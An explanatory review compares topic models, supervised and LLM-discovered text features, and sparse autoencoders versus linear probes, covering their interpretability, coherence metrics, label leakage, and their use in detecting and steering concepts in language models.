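Users can also steer topics with a language model. In TopicGPT, a language model reads a sample of the documents, proposes topics with names and short descriptions, and then assigns documents to them. The user can give it example topics at the start or edit the list before it assigns any documents. To request a topic on heart disease, the user only needs to add "cardiovascular disease" and a sentence about what it should include.

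Such a topic has no word probabilities. Its description is readable by design, but that meets only the weaker standard of interpretability, since the language model may apply the description differently from how a doctor would. Checking this would require someone to read a sample of reports, including some that the model left out of the topic. keyATM users can at least see from the word list when a topic has gone wrong, as the one for government operations did.

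## Which serves a task better, supervised features or topics?

Named features built with a known label usually predict that label better than unsupervised topics do. In the main comparison, from 2026, their advantage is large for sorting news stories and much smaller for most other tasks. Topics are better when nobody knows yet which categories a collection contains. The 2026 comparison did not include supervised dimensions trained from keywords, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2020 claim.

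The features have to be readable as well as predictive. Researchers measure readability in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words of new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) had people judge the topics instead. In their word intrusion task, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Given *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people easily pick *apple*. If a topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and are right about one time in six.

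Wrong answers are informative too. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight people who saw it chose *taxis* as the intruder, although the model had included that word in the topic.

A second task, topic intrusion, tests whether topics suit a document. People see the document's title and opening sentences with four topics. Three have the largest shares in that document, and people try to pick the fourth, the intruder. A correct choice scores 0. If someone picks a topic with a share of 0.20 when the real intruder's share is 0.01, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. People's choices mostly matched LDA's topic shares for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

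Chang and colleagues compared LDA with two other topic models, including the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together. That model usually predicted new documents best, but people found its topics the hardest to understand. LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Choosing the model that predicts new documents best can therefore produce topics that are harder to understand.

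Word intrusion would work as well on the top words of a hidden unit as on those of a supervised dimension, but it only tests whether the words belong together. The unit in the 2020 smoking network that ranked *whiner*, *meanie* and *tummy* highly would probably pass, because an intruder like *transponder* would stand out, but the unit doesn't help decide who smokes.

### Automatic coherence scores

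Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most developers of topic models use an automatic score. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of stretches. If they are unrelated, they appear together in 0.01% of stretches, and the score is 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, the score is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. A topic's coherence combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

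*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that claimed neural topic models produce more coherent topics. None of the papers had tested the claim with people. The study then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least 15 people judging each topic. Dirichlet-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure of coherence. People were somewhat better at spotting intruder words in its topics, but they gave LDA's topics higher ratings.

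Across individual topics, NPMI's correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and on the texts used to count the words. To see how this affects comparisons between models, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated each set as one model's output. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the differences that looked significant did not appear in people's judgements.

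Rare words are one reason NPMI scores and human judgments can disagree. A *New York Times* topic with the words *inc*, *6mo*, *earns*, *otc* and *rev* had an NPMI of 0.56 because these abbreviations constantly appear together in financial tables, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic with *city*, *mayor*, *state* and *governor* had an NPMI of only 0.09, but everyone identified the inserted word that didn't belong. People said they knew the words in LDA's topics more than 90% of the time, compared with 70% for Dirichlet-VAE's.

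People can also judge topics unfairly. Only 23% found the intruder in a topic that included *bedroom*, *bath*, *taxes* and *broker*, though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows the newspaper prints property listings. A radiologist might likewise understand a topic that a crowd worker would reject.

These results weaken some of the evidence about guided topic models. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain LDA had the most coherent topics by an automatic score, but people might not have preferred them. Automatic coherence scores would probably also overrate supervised dimensions. Hoyle and colleagues point out that word embeddings encode much the same information about neighbouring words as NPMI, and a supervised dimension selects words whose embeddings lie close together. A high score would therefore come partly from how the dimension selects words.

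### Agreement on a definition

If a feature has a written definition, a more direct test is to ask two people to apply it to the same texts. Simple percentages can make their agreement look too good. Suppose two doctors each mark 10 of 100 reports as mentioning family smoking, but only five of those reports are the same. They agree on 90 reports, including 85 that neither marked. Marking ten reports each at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

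κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the doctors, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a widely used scale from 1977, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces for its own labels of legal arguments, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

But high agreement doesn't rule out label leakage, which needs a separate test. Two doctors would agree almost perfectly on whether a report says "current smoker", even if that is also the label to be predicted.

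### Named features built with the label

Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, tested features for both agreement and leakage. They arranged existing methods in a grid:

| | Anonymous features | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| Built with the task's labels | Sparse probe, fine-tuned BERT | LFD, text bottleneck |
| Built without the task's labels | Full text embedding | LDA, BERTopic, keyword dictionaries |

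Despite its name, a supervised dimension would go with LDA and the dictionaries, because the person who builds it labels words rather than patients. It moves towards the top row only when fine-tuning adjusts its weights to predict the task's labels.

The text bottleneck, which Ludan and colleagues developed, is a concept bottleneck for text that relies on a language model:

1. The language model looks at labelled texts and proposes concepts, such as "food quality" for restaurant reviews.
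2. The same language model judges each text on each concept.
3. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from these judgements.
4. The language model looks at the texts with the largest errors and proposes further concepts, and the process repeats.

The language model must also judge every new text on every concept. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this requirement and notes that the original tests used only about 250 texts per dataset.

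Wang and colleagues' own method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), separates the model that proposes a feature from the models that apply it:

1. A language model compares texts with opposite labels and proposes features that might explain the difference. At first it sees two random groups. Later it sees pairs of texts that are otherwise similar, so that broad differences in subject are less useful.
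2. Each feature is either lexical or semantic. A lexical feature is a search pattern, such as one that finds a final game score. A semantic feature is a set of reading instructions, such as how to decide whether a complaint "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".
3. Two other language models apply the definition separately to the texts. If their κ is below 0.70, LFD rejects the feature.
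4. LFD keeps a surviving feature only if it improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what the features already chosen can do. A second feature that restates the label should therefore add almost nothing.
5. When no new feature helps enough, LFD stops and removes any that have become unnecessary.

### Accuracy on ten tasks

The researchers used 1,000 texts for each of ten yes-or-no tasks, half with each answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing would score 0.5. BERTopic is a topic model that groups documents by their embeddings and describes each group by its distinctive words. "Selected words" is a linear classifier that uses the individual words most strongly associated with the label. The sparse probe is a linear classifier on a 3,072-coordinate text embedding, trained with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

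| Task | LDA | BERTopic | Selected words | Text bottleneck | LFD | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement wording | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.665 | 0.585 |
| Loan applications | 0.745 | 0.615 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.715 |
| Science and technology news | 0.515 | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.915 |
| Sports news | 0.630 | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.885 | 0.990 |
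| World news | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.915 |
| Business news | 0.615 | 0.745 | 0.680 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.895 |
| Gaslighting | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.530 | 0.605 | 0.620 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.550 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| Sarcasm | 0.520 | 0.545 | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.575 | 0.750 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.740 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.870 |
| Mean as published | 0.580 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.790 |

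(BERTopic's ten scores actually average 0.649, which doesn't change the order of the methods.)

On average, the named features built with labels beat both topic models, and the anonymous probe scored highest of all. However, the gap varies widely between tasks. LFD averages 0.825 against LDA's 0.586 on the four news tasks, but 0.631 against 0.576 on the other six, so more than half of LFD's overall lead comes from news.

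LDA probably scores poorly on the news tasks more because it had little text to learn from than because it had no labels. BERTopic doesn't use labels either, yet it averages 0.789 on these tasks, close to LFD. It starts from embeddings that a network learned from a large amount of other text, whereas LDA had to learn which words go together from at most 1,000 short stories. On the other six tasks, BERTopic does slightly worse than LDA.

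LDA was also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it as many topics as LFD had features, from three for loans to 33 for sports. Someone using LDA would normally try several numbers of topics and keep the best.

Two results go against the overall ranking: LDA beats LFD on consumer complaints, 0.595 to 0.565, and beats the sparse probe on loan applications, 0.745 to 0.715. Neither result means much on its own. All the scores are multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with a test set of 200 texts. If so, each gap of 0.030 is only six texts. The researchers also used only one train-test split per task and did not rerun LFD's feature search to see how much its results vary.

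Of the methods compared, the selected words are the closest to a dictionary. They beat LDA on six tasks, lost on three and tied on one. On deceptive reviews, they scored 0.740, while LFD and the text bottleneck scored about 0.60. Fake reviews may differ from real ones in small habits of wording that are hard to state as a concept. But the program chose these words using the labels, so their scores don't show how well a hand-written dictionary or a supervised dimension would do.

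Classifiers that use readable LDA topics can also be nearly as accurate as those that use embeddings with unnamed dimensions. *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes* (2022) compared a classifier that used LDA topics with one that used document embeddings, and they performed similarly. The κ between their predictions was 0.633, so they often agreed about individual patients as well.

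### Were LFD's features clearer?

LFD and the text bottleneck were equally accurate overall, so the case for LFD depends on whether people can apply its features. For each of two tasks, at least three people applied each feature to the same 25 texts. The text bottleneck had been more accurate on one task and LFD on the other.

| Task | Agreement between | LFD | Text bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
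| Sarcasm | two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | people and language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | people and language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People agreed far more about LFD's features than about the text bottleneck's concepts. For those concepts, people's low agreement with the language model is probably more serious than their low agreement with each other. A reviewer who looks up "subtle irony" and applies it to a disputed text will often reach a different answer from the one the classifier used. The classifier might still be accurate, but the reviewer can't check its named reasons.

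However, much of LFD's advantage seems to come from its search patterns. Raters can easily agree on whether a text contains a final score. For the five semantic features of science news with enough human ratings, the average κ between people was only 0.39, slightly below the text bottleneck's 0.45. The two language models had a κ of 0.75 on the same features, above LFD's cut-off. So some definitions passed the screen even though people did not apply them consistently.

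A short calculation shows what the cut-off is meant to guarantee. Suppose a feature is present in half the texts, and two raters each make mistakes at a rate of η, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)² + η². Since chance agreement is 0.5, this gives

κ = (1 − 2η)²

A κ of 0.70 therefore means an error rate of about 8%, but the rate can be much higher if the two models make the same mistakes. Language models often agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), every pair among seven models had a κ above 0.9 when they sorted 1,097 biological tests by format. High agreement could mean that the task was easy or that the models learned similar habits from similar data, and only a comparison with people can show which. Wang and colleagues made that comparison, and for semantic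 features they treat the models' agreement as an upper limit on agreement between people.

The human figures are also rough for rare features because they are based on only 25 texts. If one person finds a feature in two texts and another finds it in only one of them, that single disagreement lowers κ from 1 to about 0.65. The researchers report a wide spread across LFD's features, with a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.28.

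The two methods also used different language models to propose what they measured. The text bottleneck proposed its concepts with the small model GPT-4o mini, while LFD proposed its features with Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model. Both used GPT-4o mini to apply them. Some of the difference in clarity might come from LFD's stronger proposer, and running both methods with the same models would show whether it does.

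Just asking a stronger model may not be enough, though. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items in pairs and explain their choices, then combines the explanations statistically. This method recovered features significantly better than asking GPT-5.4 directly and matched the accuracy of established methods with fewer features.

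### When a feature restates the label

For sports news, one of the two concepts the text bottleneck found was "mention of athlete or sports team". This concept alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.972, and adding the other raised it only to 0.980. The bottleneck therefore relied almost entirely on a language model judging whether a story mentioned an athlete or team, which is nearly the same as judging whether it was about sport.

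Wang and colleagues detect this by measuring how strongly a feature correlates with the label. When both are present in half the texts, the correlation is

2 × balanced accuracy − 1

For the athlete concept this gives 0.944, matching the 0.94 they report. They count a concept as a near-paraphrase of the label if its correlation is above 0.60, and the text bottleneck had at least one such concept for each of the four news tasks. LFD's highest correlation was 0.59, for a loan feature called "standard bio template".

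The measure does not distinguish features that restate the label from features that predict it well. The text bottleneck's concept "mock sincerity" is practically a definition of sarcasm, but it stayed below the limit because the language model applied it with a balanced accuracy of only 0.713. A feature can also predict a label very well and still be informative. If a search pattern for "packs per day" identified nearly all current smokers, a doctor could check it in seconds and might find it useful despite its high correlation with the label.

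As a second check, thirty-eight people rated how far each feature gave away the answer, from 1 (heavy leakage) to 5 (none). LFD's features had better average ratings on all ten tasks. The gap for sarcasm was 1.93 points, and four of the text bottleneck's six sarcasm concepts, including "mock sincerity", received the lowest possible rating.

Avoiding leakage leaves more features to read. LFD typically used about 21 per task, while the text bottleneck used six. LFD also cost $5–15 for each dataset of 1,000 texts, compared with $1–2 for the text bottleneck, and took three to ten hours. After that, LFD's search patterns run on new texts almost for free, but a person or model still has to apply its semantic instructions.

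The anonymous probe is probably the better choice for someone who only needs accurate predictions, since it scored eight percentage points higher than LFD on average. Fine-tuned BERT might do better still. Wang and colleagues name it as a baseline, but their results table has no score for it.

### Topics as a guide for people

Many people use topics to work out what the labels should be, and predicting a fixed label doesn't test that use. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Automated Evaluation Metrics*, tested it with a tool called TENOR. A user reads documents, invents labels and assigns one to each document. A classifier learns from these labels and suggests which documents to label next, choosing those it is least certain about. With a topic model, the tool also groups the documents by their main topic and highlights the topic's words in the text.

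Sixty people spent an hour each labelling bills from the US Congress. A quarter had no topic model, and the others each had LDA, supervised LDA or the contextualised topic model (CTM), a neural model that combines word counts with sentence embeddings. The researchers compared the resulting categories with the official ones. One measure was purity, the share of bills in a user's category that belong to its most common official category. If 40 of the 50 bills in someone's "medicine" category are officially about health, its purity is 0.8. A user who gave every bill its own label would score a perfect 1, so the researchers also used two measures that correct for chance.

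All three topic models helped people reach better categories sooner. CTM did best, followed by LDA and then supervised LDA. Users without a topic model were also significantly less satisfied than those in the other three groups.

Supervised LDA probably did worse than plain LDA because it had poor labels to learn from. Halfway through the hour, a user might have labelled 30 bills, and supervised LDA treated the classifier's predicted labels for all the others as correct. But its users relied on the highlighted words significantly more than LDA's users did. This suggests that supervision can make topics fit a person's purpose better, but needs reliable labels to make them more accurate, which a project doesn't have while it is still deciding what its labels should be.

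The study's simulation with artificial users gives another reason to distrust coherence scores. The embedded topic model had the highest NPMI, 0.21 compared with LDA's 0.07, but led to the worst categories. BERTopic, at 0.15, did worse than LDA on one of the two datasets. It had a large lead on Wang and colleagues' news tasks, however, so neither BERTopic nor LDA is reliably better.

In a follow-up, six specialists in disaster resilience labelled documents from their own field using LDA or CTM. CTM did better on two of the three measures. One specialist found LDA's topic words unhelpful, apparently because they were too general for someone who already knew the subject. An expert who can name the important concepts in advance may therefore gain less from topics, and would be better able to choose seeds for a supervised dimension.

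### Seed words or outcomes?

People can guide a topic model with seed words or with the outcome they want to explain. Lee, Manzoor and Cheng (2021) provide a rare comparison of the two on the same data in *Focused Concept Miner (FCM)*. They studied which themes in product reviews went with a purchase, using records of 58,229 occasions when shoppers at a British online retailer read a product's reviews.

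FCM places words and concepts in the same embedding space, so a person can read a concept by listing the words nearest to it. It represents each document as a mixture of concepts and predicts a purchase from their shares. During training, it minimises

word loss + sparsity penalty + diversity penalty + ρ × prediction loss

The word loss keeps words with similar uses close together, as in word2vec. The sparsity penalty favors using few concepts per document, and the diversity penalty pushes concepts apart. A larger ρ gives more weight to predicting purchases.

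The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a random purchase above a random non-purchase.

| Method | Guidance for the topics or concepts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | None | 0.609 |
| Supervised LDA | Purchases | 0.604 |
| Seeded LDA | Words for price and quality | 0.809 |
| FCM | Purchases | 0.889 |
| Convolutional network | No named concepts | 0.919 |

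Giving LDA the purchases as labels made no difference, which fits the weak influence of single labels on supervised LDA, but giving it seed words raised the AUC by 0.2. Lee and colleagues took the seed words from established research on what makes people buy things, so the gain is encouraging evidence for choosing concepts in advance when a person knows the subject well. Seed words chosen by someone who knows the subject less well might not help nearly as much.

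FCM did better still, but its inputs also included facts such as the product's price and average rating, so its score doesn't measure the concepts alone. People found its concepts clearer than LDA's topics, seeing an average of 2.8 different ideas in each FCM word list and 4.2 in each LDA list. They rated FCM's lists modestly more useful for deciding on a purchase, at 4.4 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for LDA's. FCM's lists still contain stray words. The list the researchers named "serviceability" includes *replace* and *return*, but also *lovely* and *room*.

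In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used FCM to find concepts in appeals for school funding. They trained it once to predict which appeals would succeed and once to predict which would fail. Some concepts changed between the two runs. For example, "music and physical education" became "music and STEM", and a new concept about special teaching tools appeared. They take this as a sign that the choice of outcome affects which concepts FCM finds.

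Predicting failure is the same problem as predicting success, because reversing every label and the sign of every prediction weight leaves the training loss unchanged. If the two runs used the same data, the new concepts must therefore come from chance differences between the runs, and FCM would share this problem with LDA. A third run, which predicted a different outcome, is better evidence that the outcome changes the concepts, but it too would need repeating to show which changes were due to the outcome.

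### When topics are the better choice

Lee and colleagues offer a flowchart for choosing a method, and most of it fits the other evidence. They recommend LDA when the concepts are unknown and there is no outcome to guide the search. If the concepts are known, they suggest seeded LDA or having people label the texts. If only prediction matters, they recommend an ordinary neural network or a similar method without named features.

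Topics suit a hospital with 20 years of unsorted reports. A supervised dimension for smoking would find the smoking reports but would not reveal that hundreds of others concern a faulty scanner. LDA might reveal this if the scanner is mentioned often enough to form a topic. Topics also suit collections full of local abbreviations that pretrained embeddings lack.

Once the hospital knows what it wants to count, named features with fixed definitions are easier to defend than topics. Their meaning doesn't change when someone adds reports and refits a model, and another hospital can apply the same definitions to its own reports.

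The two approaches also work well in sequence. The hospital could run LDA on half of its reports, discover the scanner problem, and use the topic's most relevant words as seeds for a supervised dimension. It should then count the scanner reports in the other half, because measuring a theme in the documents it came from would be circular.

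## Does the same difference appear inside large language models?

The same difference largely appears inside large language models. A linear probe trained on labelled examples usually detects a concept chosen in advance better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. SAEs, like topic models, are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed. This pattern doesn't hold for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations. A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it, whether or not the direction came from labels.

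### The SAE objective

A probe's training loss compares its answers with labels, but an SAE's loss contains no labels. The SAE's encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's vector and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. In the version given in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), training minimises

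‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and β sets its weight.

When two descriptions are equally accurate, the penalty favours the one with the lower total activation. Suppose an SAE has a sports feature with vector (1, 0), an animal feature with vector (0, 1) and a third feature with vector (0.71, 0.71), and that h, the vector for *bat*, is also (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild *bat* from the sports and animal features at 0.71 each, for a total activation of 1.42, or from the third feature alone, for a total of 1. Training therefore favours a separate *bat* feature, even though nobody specified one, and the sports feature is incomplete because it misses *bat*.

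*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Linear probes therefore relate to SAEs much as supervised dimensions relate to topics.

### Deriving an SAE from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, make the comparison mathematical. They keep LDA's imaginary writer but replace words with small vectors. Their model produces the embedding of a document in four steps:

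1. Draw the document's topic shares, θ, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which corresponds to the number of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to the shares, then draw a direction near that topic's own direction and a strength.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add some random noise.

For example, suppose the lung topic has direction (1, 0) and the heart topic has direction (0, 1). A report that is 70% about lungs and 30% about the heart, with a total strength of 10, will have an embedding near (7, 3). LDA's expected word counts are also a weighted sum of topics.

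To get from here to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions:

- There are very many contributions, and each is very small, so their total stays finite.
- Every contribution to a topic points exactly along that topic's direction.
- Given the topic shares, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

Let the columns of W be the topic directions and aₖ the total strength of topic k. The embedding D is then Wa plus noise, which is how an SAE's decoder rebuilds its input. The remaining task is to find the most probable strengths for a given embedding. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, and the best solution minimises

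‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and s is the sum of the strengths. The constants β and κ describe the gamma distribution assumed for s, and αₖ describe the distribution of the topic shares. If κ and every αₖ equal 1, the last two terms disappear. Because the strengths can't be negative, s equals Σ|aₖ|, so the remaining two terms are the SAE loss, apart from the scaling. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features can be derived similarly, by replacing the first assumption with a hard limit.

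One step of the argument is valid only if κ is large, so that the strengths match the document's topic shares, but the last step sets κ to 1. With κ = 1, a document split equally between two topics would get more than 80% of its strength from one of them about 59% of the time. The link between an SAE's activations and LDA's topic shares is therefore looser than the paper's title suggests.

The same loss also follows from a simpler assumption that doesn't involve topics. If each feature's activation independently follows an exponential distribution with rate β, the negative logarithm of its density is βaₖ plus a constant, which again gives the sparsity penalty. The topic-model derivation therefore shows one way to read an SAE, but other readings remain possible. The topic reading seems most natural when the input is the embedding of a whole document. Inside a language model, an activation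 vector usually belongs to one word in its context, and it is less clear what it would mean for that word to be 70% about lungs.

### Coherence of SAE topics

An SAE has many more features than the number of topics most people want, and its features have no word probabilities. After training the SAE, Girrbach and Akata therefore learn a distribution over words for each feature from the documents that activate it, with a separate background distribution to absorb common words. They then merge features whose words have similar embeddings until they have the number of topics they want. Changing from 50 topics to 100 only requires repeating the merging, whereas LDA would require refitting the model.

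They tested the method on newsgroup posts, film and restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets, and compared it with eight neural topic models. The main test was word intrusion, with the language model Phi-4 as the judge. Guessing would be right one time in six.

| Number of topics | SAE topics | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.31% | 44.61% |
| 500 | 40.49% | 31.79% |

These differences are large, but the baselines did not include classical LDA. This matters because people in Hoyle and colleagues' study rated LDA's topics above those of a neural model with a much better automatic score. Girrbach and Akata cite earlier evidence that language models judge topics much as people do, but they don't report human judgements of these topics. The merging step may also raise the scores, since it groups features with similar words. Applying the same step to the many small topics of another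 model would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE.

### Detecting a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and unsupervised features on the same concepts. The comparison used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had an SAE feature that was supposed to match it.

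For each concept, the supervised methods had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. The test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense, such as one that mentions a baseball bat when the concept is the flying animal. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for detection and steering together.

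The table shows averages over the four layers. AUC measures detection, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
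| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detected concepts far better than the SAE features chosen by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to choose a feature from the same SAE, about nine-tenths of the gap disappeared. The SAEs usually contained a feature that detected the concept well, but the published descriptions often led to a different one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, because the automatic method that produced them tends to pick out individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

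The texts may have favoured the trained methods too. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it. A classifier could therefore learn differences between the two models' writing styles, which may be one reason simple word counts did so well. Style would not help on the hard negatives, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those as well.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test, using labels to choose SAE features. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they recorded the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the last word or word piece of every text. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between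 the two classes. They compared this method with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

With so many methods, one of them can look best on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task and then measured its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

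Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found that SAE probes gave no average improvement at any point. This includes the smallest training sets, where SAEs might be expected to help most because their features already separate many concepts. SAE probes also did not help when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. These results give little reason to expect that a ready-made dictionary of features will reduce the number of labels needed.

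SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. The feature responded mainly to the English phrase, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify a language.

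Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last position. When they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Girrbach and Akata also cite Smith and colleagues' negative results from Google DeepMind in 2025 as evidence that SAEs are inferior to linear probes.

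### Themes or handles?

Girrbach and Akata infer from their derivation that SAE features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". If so, a feature would describe what a text is about but would be of little use for changing what the model writes. They also cite earlier failures to steer models using SAEs as support.

The theory can't answer this question, because the SAE loss depends only on how well the features reconstruct the activations, while a feature's effect on the output depends on the later layers. Two features could be equally useful for reconstruction even if only one lies in a direction that the later layers use.

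Experiments can test it by adding a multiple of a feature's vector v to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

In AxBench, a language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This penalises a method that makes every answer about bats but ignores the question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

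SAE features scored only 0.165 on steering, while telling the model in its prompt to include the concept scored 0.894. Using labels to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but scored even lower than the SAE features on steering, at 0.098, so poor steering is evidently not specific to unsupervised features.

A probe can detect a feature perfectly and still change other things when its weights are used for steering. Suppose smoking raises a text's first coordinate by 1, and formal language raises both coordinates by the same amount, n. Texts about smoking then have activations (1 + n, n) and other texts have (n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the effect of formality and separates the two groups perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers the second coordinate, which smoking doesn't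 affect. If both groups are equally formal on average, the difference in means is (1, 0), and adding it changes only the first coordinate, as smoking does. This may help explain why difference in means steered better than the probe.

How well SAE features steer a model depends largely on which features are chosen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. Few features scored highly as both types. When they removed features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

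Later results differ on how much this filter helps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering in three models when researchers choose features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next word. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model chose features using descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output. On 500 concepts from AxBench, this method scored 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, averaged over different numbers of retained features. These figures imply that Arad and colleagues' filter scored about 6% lower than no filter in this test. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so even the best selection was far below prompting.

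Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much higher scores by using labelled data to name the features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's word pieces that activated it and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped tags with few posts and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites' subjects, the resulting features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench.

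This is good evidence that some SAE features can be used to steer a model, but the results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's. The tags were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also worked better with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the concepts for which they had found the best features, while someone who needs to steer a model on a specific concept, such as smoking, may not find a suitable feature in the dictionary. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, which might have put SAEs at a disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

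Dropping the filter for effects on the output made little difference to Jørgensen and Hansen's results. Features that matched a tag well in the posts also tended to steer the model towards it. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' finding that the two properties rarely occur together. The findings may differ because broad subjects such as baseball behave differently from the narrower patterns that most SAE features track.

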